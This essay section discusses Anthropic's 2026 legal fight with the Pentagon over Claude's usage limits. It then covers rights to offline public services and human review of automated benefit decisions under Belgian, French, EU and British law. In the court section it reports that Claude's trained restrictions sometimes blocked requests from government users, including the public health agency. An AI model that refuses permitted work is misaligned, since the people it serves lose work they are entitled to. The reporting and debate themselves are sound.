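American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose and attack targets by itself.

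Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. A law-following AI would not have resolved the company's dispute with the Pentagon, because the Pentagon was asking only for uses it considered lawful.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems. He warned that he might instead invoke a law that could force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

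Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

The government's argument resembles Weber's. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot embed its product in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In its view, officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war.

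### Two laws, two rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage.

The evidence also counted against the government, whose whole justification was a four-page memo. The Pentagon tested each new model before installing it, and Anthropic could not see, change or switch off the models afterwards. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The day after the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close". Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. She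 added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with no bad motive required.

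Writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas treated Anthropic's influence over Claude as a security risk. The company trains restrictions into the model, and he counted its constitution among them. Such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

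The worry about reliability is reasonable, because an army needs to know what its software will do, and a model trained on broad principles is harder to predict than one with a fixed list of forbidden tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

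But the reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every developer influences what its model will refuse. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. An incident it cited there also seems fairly ordinary. The commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

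Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words indicated different threats.

The courts even disagreed about notice. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The appeals court considered it enough that the Pentagon told the company promptly and then let it contest the decision. The law in that case allows officials to delay notice when national security is urgent. If the Pentagon had told a law-following agent to cut Anthropic off that March, the agent would have faced much the same question as in the tenants' case, which two federal courts later answered differently.

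On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that they would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the court reverses it.

### What applies to a benefits office

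Both rulings concern a dispute about weapons and surveillance, and neither court had to decide whether an AI should obey an order to break a benefits law. The appeals court gave the Pentagon extra deference because national security was at stake. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it referred to "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A housing benefit office could rarely make that argument. It also usually has time to send a letter or ask a lawyer, while a commander in battle may not have that time.

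The dispute over surveillance is more relevant to benefits work because agencies hold the addresses, incomes and medical details of millions of people. If a government combined these records to track people rather than to check their claims, a supplier's ban on mass surveillance might apply.

Dependence on a supplier is a problem for any agency. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider could go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use the government's dependence to blackmail it. The government itself can also interrupt the service. After Trump's order, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude, and the health department, which oversees Medicaid, announced that it was disabling its version. If a benefits office had been using Claude to process claims, it would have needed another model or enough trained staff to take over within days.

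Because the government can choose its supplier, it also has a say over the AI's values. An agency that dislikes one model's refusals can look for a more obedient one, and the public may never hear about it. Parliament could make that choice public by writing the limits into the purchasing rules. If it required every benefits agent to refuse orders to stop payments without notice, an agent that refused would be following Parliament's rule rather than a private company's. The agency could test for this before signing the contract by giving each competing agent the minister's order about the 6,000 tenants.

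## The legal right to a human official or an offline route

Some laws entitle citizens to deal with the state without a computer, and others entitle them to have a person decide or review their case. One right does not guarantee the other. For example, a counter clerk may only be able to type a claim into the software that rejects it, and the official who could overturn the rejection may be reachable only through a web form.

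### Brussels: from "and/or" to "and"

In 2022 the Brussels regional government was preparing a law to put all dealings with regional and municipal authorities online. It expected faster processing and far fewer lost files. That November, 200 associations signed an open letter calling the plan discriminatory, and opponents protested in December. The government approved a first draft in March 2023. In *Pourquoi nous nous opposons à l’avant-projet d’ordonnance ‘Bruxelles numérique’* (2023), the literacy charity Lire et Ecrire objected that the draft did not guarantee counters open to everyone.

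The draft required authorities to offer at least a counter "and/or" a telephone service, plus contact by post. The Fédération des Services Sociaux objected to the "or", which would have let an authority close its counter and keep a phone line. In August 2023 the Council of State, which advises on Belgian bills, also asked the government to justify that choice. It warned that a reform that cut many people off from public services would be unconstitutional. It wanted the law to state a right to an offline alternative and to set minimum standards for its cost, quality, opening hours and distance from users.

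Article 13 of the final law, adopted in early 2024, requires authorities to help people with online procedures and to offer an alternative to them. The alternative must include at least a counter, a telephone service and contact by post, with all three required. According to Lire et Ecrire (2024), Farida Tahar, a Green member of the Brussels parliament, credited the associations with the change.

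Two exceptions still worried the critics. An authority could replace the counter, telephone or post with other measures that gave an equivalent service. It could also, if it documented its reasons, ignore requirements that imposed a "disproportionate burden", a term the law did not define. The Council of State had suggested the burden exception because some technology for disabled users might be impractical. The drafters extended it to the offline alternative.

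### What the Constitutional Court decided

Fourteen associations and two trade unions asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to strike out both exceptions. Unia, the national equality body, supported them and told the court that half of people aged 55 to 74, and six in ten people with a health problem, were at risk of exclusion from digital services. The Brussels authorities replied that it would be unreasonable to demand all three channels from every small office. They said an equivalent could be a travelling official or a counter run by another authority, but not a video tutorial.

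The Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 126/2025* (2025) rejected the associations' challenge, but only on condition that authorities read the law in a way that gives the associations much of the protection they wanted. Any replacement must be offline and provide a service at least as good as each of the three channels. An authority also cannot use the burden exception to drop the three channels or their equivalent.

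In the court's view, the constitution requires enough measures to give everyone equal access, and a law is discriminatory if people who struggle with computers lose effective access because there is no offline route. The court did not recognise a constitutional right to a counter as such.

The guarantee requires opening hours that suit the public, but the law sets no minimum number of hours and no maximum distance to a counter. Residents can report a breach, though the associations argued that this leads only to recommendations. Someone whose local counter opens two mornings a week may have to ask a judge whether that is adequate.

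### France's staffed centres

In 2018 the French government set a target of putting all administrative procedures online by 2022. Many rural areas had already lost their local tax, post and benefit offices, which was a common complaint during the yellow vest protests of 2018 and 2019. The government responded with France Services, a network of centres where advisers help people deal with twelve organisations, including the pension, tax and family benefit offices. By June 2026 there were 2,865 centres, and 99.7 percent of people lived within 20 minutes of one, according to *Maisons France Services dans les quartiers prioritaires* (Reynaud and Patru, 2026), a report for the French Senate.

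The Cour des comptes' *Programme France Services (2020-2023)* (2024), a state audit, reports that requests to the centres rose from 1.17 million in 2020 to nearly 9 million in 2023. Advisers dealt with 82 percent of them on the spot, and over 90 percent of users were satisfied. These figures leave out people who have never heard of the centres, which rely mainly on word of mouth. Only 6 percent of users were under 26, although nearly a quarter of adults aged 18 to 24 fear making a mistake in online procedures, according to the Sénat's *Accès au service public*.

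The Défenseur des droits, the independent authority that handles complaints about public services, surveyed 5,030 people in France for *Relations des usagers avec les services publics* (2025). It found that 61 percent had difficulty with administrative procedures, compared with 39 percent in 2016. The two figures are not fully comparable because the new survey dropped "rarely" as an answer, but the share who often had difficulty also rose, from 6 to 16 percent. However, fewer people reported a specific problem with a public service in the past five years, 42 percent compared with 54 percent.

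Of those who had a problem, 72 percent found it hard to reach anyone, almost twice the share in 2016. Among people who contacted the service again, 72 percent of those who went in person said the problem was solved, compared with 56 percent of those who wrote. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of problem people take to an office, but it suggests that a counter helps people more than a postal address does.

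A France Services adviser can help with a claim but cannot decide it. If a pension office has lost a file, the adviser has to contact that office like anyone else, and the Sénat has asked for dedicated phone lines for advisers. The centres also do not handle immigration cases. Foreigners have to apply for many residence permits through an online system, and when it blocks them, many go to court just to get a decision, according to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025*.

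The Senate's inquiry concluded that the state should guarantee people a choice of channel. Danish law, by contrast, makes digital contact compulsory, with telephone and post as exceptions, and over 90 percent of exchanges with the administration are now digital.

### Who pays for the second channel

The Cour des comptes put the total cost of France Services, a staffed service that runs alongside digital ones, at about €350 million in 2024. Dividing this by the 9 million requests made in 2023 gives about €39 per request.

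A typical centre costs about €100,000 a year to run, or €200,000 in a poor urban neighbourhood, but the central subsidy is €47,500 everywhere. Local authorities host two-thirds of the centres and have to pay much of the difference, so an agency can report a saving from going online while a town council pays for the adviser. Reynaud and Patru describe a paradox in which public services go online partly to save money but create a need for people to help those who cannot manage the new procedures.

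Other organisations take on some of the work too. The Défenseur des droits received 165,011 complaints and requests for information in 2025, 60 percent more than in 2019. It thinks people sometimes turn to its local representatives because a counter has closed.

The €39 is also a gross figure, which leaves out the savings when a visit to an adviser prevents a failed application, several phone calls or a court case. In the United States, Deshpande and Li estimated that closing Social Security offices cost society over five times what it saved. That result may not apply to a village centre with few visitors, but many agencies can share such a centre's staff and premises. The Belgian ruling does not rule out such sharing, provided that the shared counter is as good as the one it replaces.

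### When software has made the decision

The right to a human decision in the European Union comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It applies when three conditions are met:

- there is a decision about a person
- the decision is based solely on automated processing
- it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way

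Such decisions are forbidden in principle, even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency will usually need a law authorising the decision, and that law must at least let people give their side, contest the decision and have an official step in.

The word "solely" offers a way round the ban, because an organisation can have a person sign off whatever the computer proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) made this harder. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, though SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

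The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to give her one.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores benefit claimants for fraud. If an agency stops payments almost every time the score is high, Article 22 may still apply even if an official signs each decision. The Dutch childcare model is a harder case because its score determined which files officials opened, and the officials then decided what the parents owed. A court would have to consider how much the score influenced the officials' decisions and whether being selected for a check was a serious enough effect.

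### An explanation that a citizen can use

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may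 see, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

This standard suits Rosa, the cleaner whose back pay made her income look too high. A useful letter would explain that the software had used monthly earnings of 1,300, 1,300 and 2,200, that their average was 1,600 and that the limit was 1,500. It would add that she would have qualified if she had earned less than 1,900 in the third month. She could then see that the 900 in back pay had caused the refusal, which she could not learn from the source code or from a letter that said only "income too high".

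### The AI Act and the British rule

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. Developers must test these systems for accuracy, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An agency that uses one must assess its effect on fundamental rights, tell claimants that it is being used and assign trained staff with the authority to overrule it. Those staff must also know that people tend to trust computers too much.

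A person harmed by such a decision can ask the agency to explain the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22, this right also applies when an official made the final decision using the AI's output.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The Act may also not cover some of the software that has caused the most trouble, because its definition of AI generally excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A formula like Robodebt's income averaging would probably be excluded. The GDPR applies whether or not a program counts as AI.

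Britain kept its version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have generally been free to make significant decisions by computer alone. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The British text is clearer than the EU's about which decisions count as automated, because it includes any decision in which no person was meaningfully involved.

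The change matters less for British benefits than for banks or employers, because a 1998 law already allowed computers to make benefit decisions. The stricter rule still applies to disability claims, because they depend on health data.

### What Rosa can demand

Suppose Rosa lives in Brussels, a regional agency pays the rent benefit and its software refused her without any official looking at the case.

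| Right | What she can demand | From whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels law, Article 13 | A counter, telephone service and postal contact, or an offline equivalent | The agency | Now, but with no fixed time for a reply |
| GDPR, explanation | The data used and how they led to the refusal | The agency | One month, or three if the request is complex |
| GDPR, Article 22 | An official who reconsiders the case and hears her side | The agency | The same limits for telling her what it has done |
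| AI Act | The AI's role and the main reasons for the decision | The agency | From 2 December 2027 for new systems, with no fixed time for a reply |

If another company's score had determined her claim, she could also demand an explanation from that company under the SCHUFA ruling. The AI Act would probably not help her, because software that averages three numbers is unlikely to count as AI.

None of these rights entitles her to the rent benefit. To get it, she needs the agency or a court to accept that the 900 belongs to the previous year. She should also file an ordinary appeal without waiting for the explanation, because requesting an explanation does not necessarily pause the appeal deadline. In Britain, most benefit claimants have one month to ask for a decision to be reconsidered, but the department has no legal deadline for answering.

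The rights are most useful together. At the counter, Rosa can show a clerk the payslip that mentions back pay. Article 22 should ensure that the payslip reaches someone who can change the decision.

### What a review is worth

Critics of human review say officials will approve whatever the computer decided. The Los Angeles trial, in which caseworkers often accepted wrong suggestions, gives this some support. A reviewer who sees only the software's three numbers would probably refuse Rosa again.

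Nobody seems to have published how often people succeed when they use Article 22 against a benefits agency. Results from other kinds of review vary widely. The quick first check of Dutch compensation claims missed thousands of victims. In Britain, tribunals have for years overturned well over half of the decisions they hear on the main disability benefit. People with strong cases are more likely to reach a hearing, so this does not mean that most decisions are wrong. But a tribunal is independent of the department, and it can question the claimant and consider new evidence. A hurried colleague of the original decision-maker may lack the time or authority to do either.

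Even a good review helps only those who ask for it. Suppose software refuses benefits to 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. Three hundred ask for a review, including 200 of the wrongly refused, and officials correct 150 decisions. That leaves 850 people without money they are owed, even though half of the reviews succeeded and the safeguard appears to work. In the French survey, 23 percent of people said they had given up claiming something they were entitled to, most often because the procedure was too complicated.

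An agency could reach more of the 850 by having officials check a random sample of uncontested refusals. It could also require reviewers to tell the team that maintains the software what caused each decision they overturn, so that a correction for Rosa also reaches other tenants with back pay.
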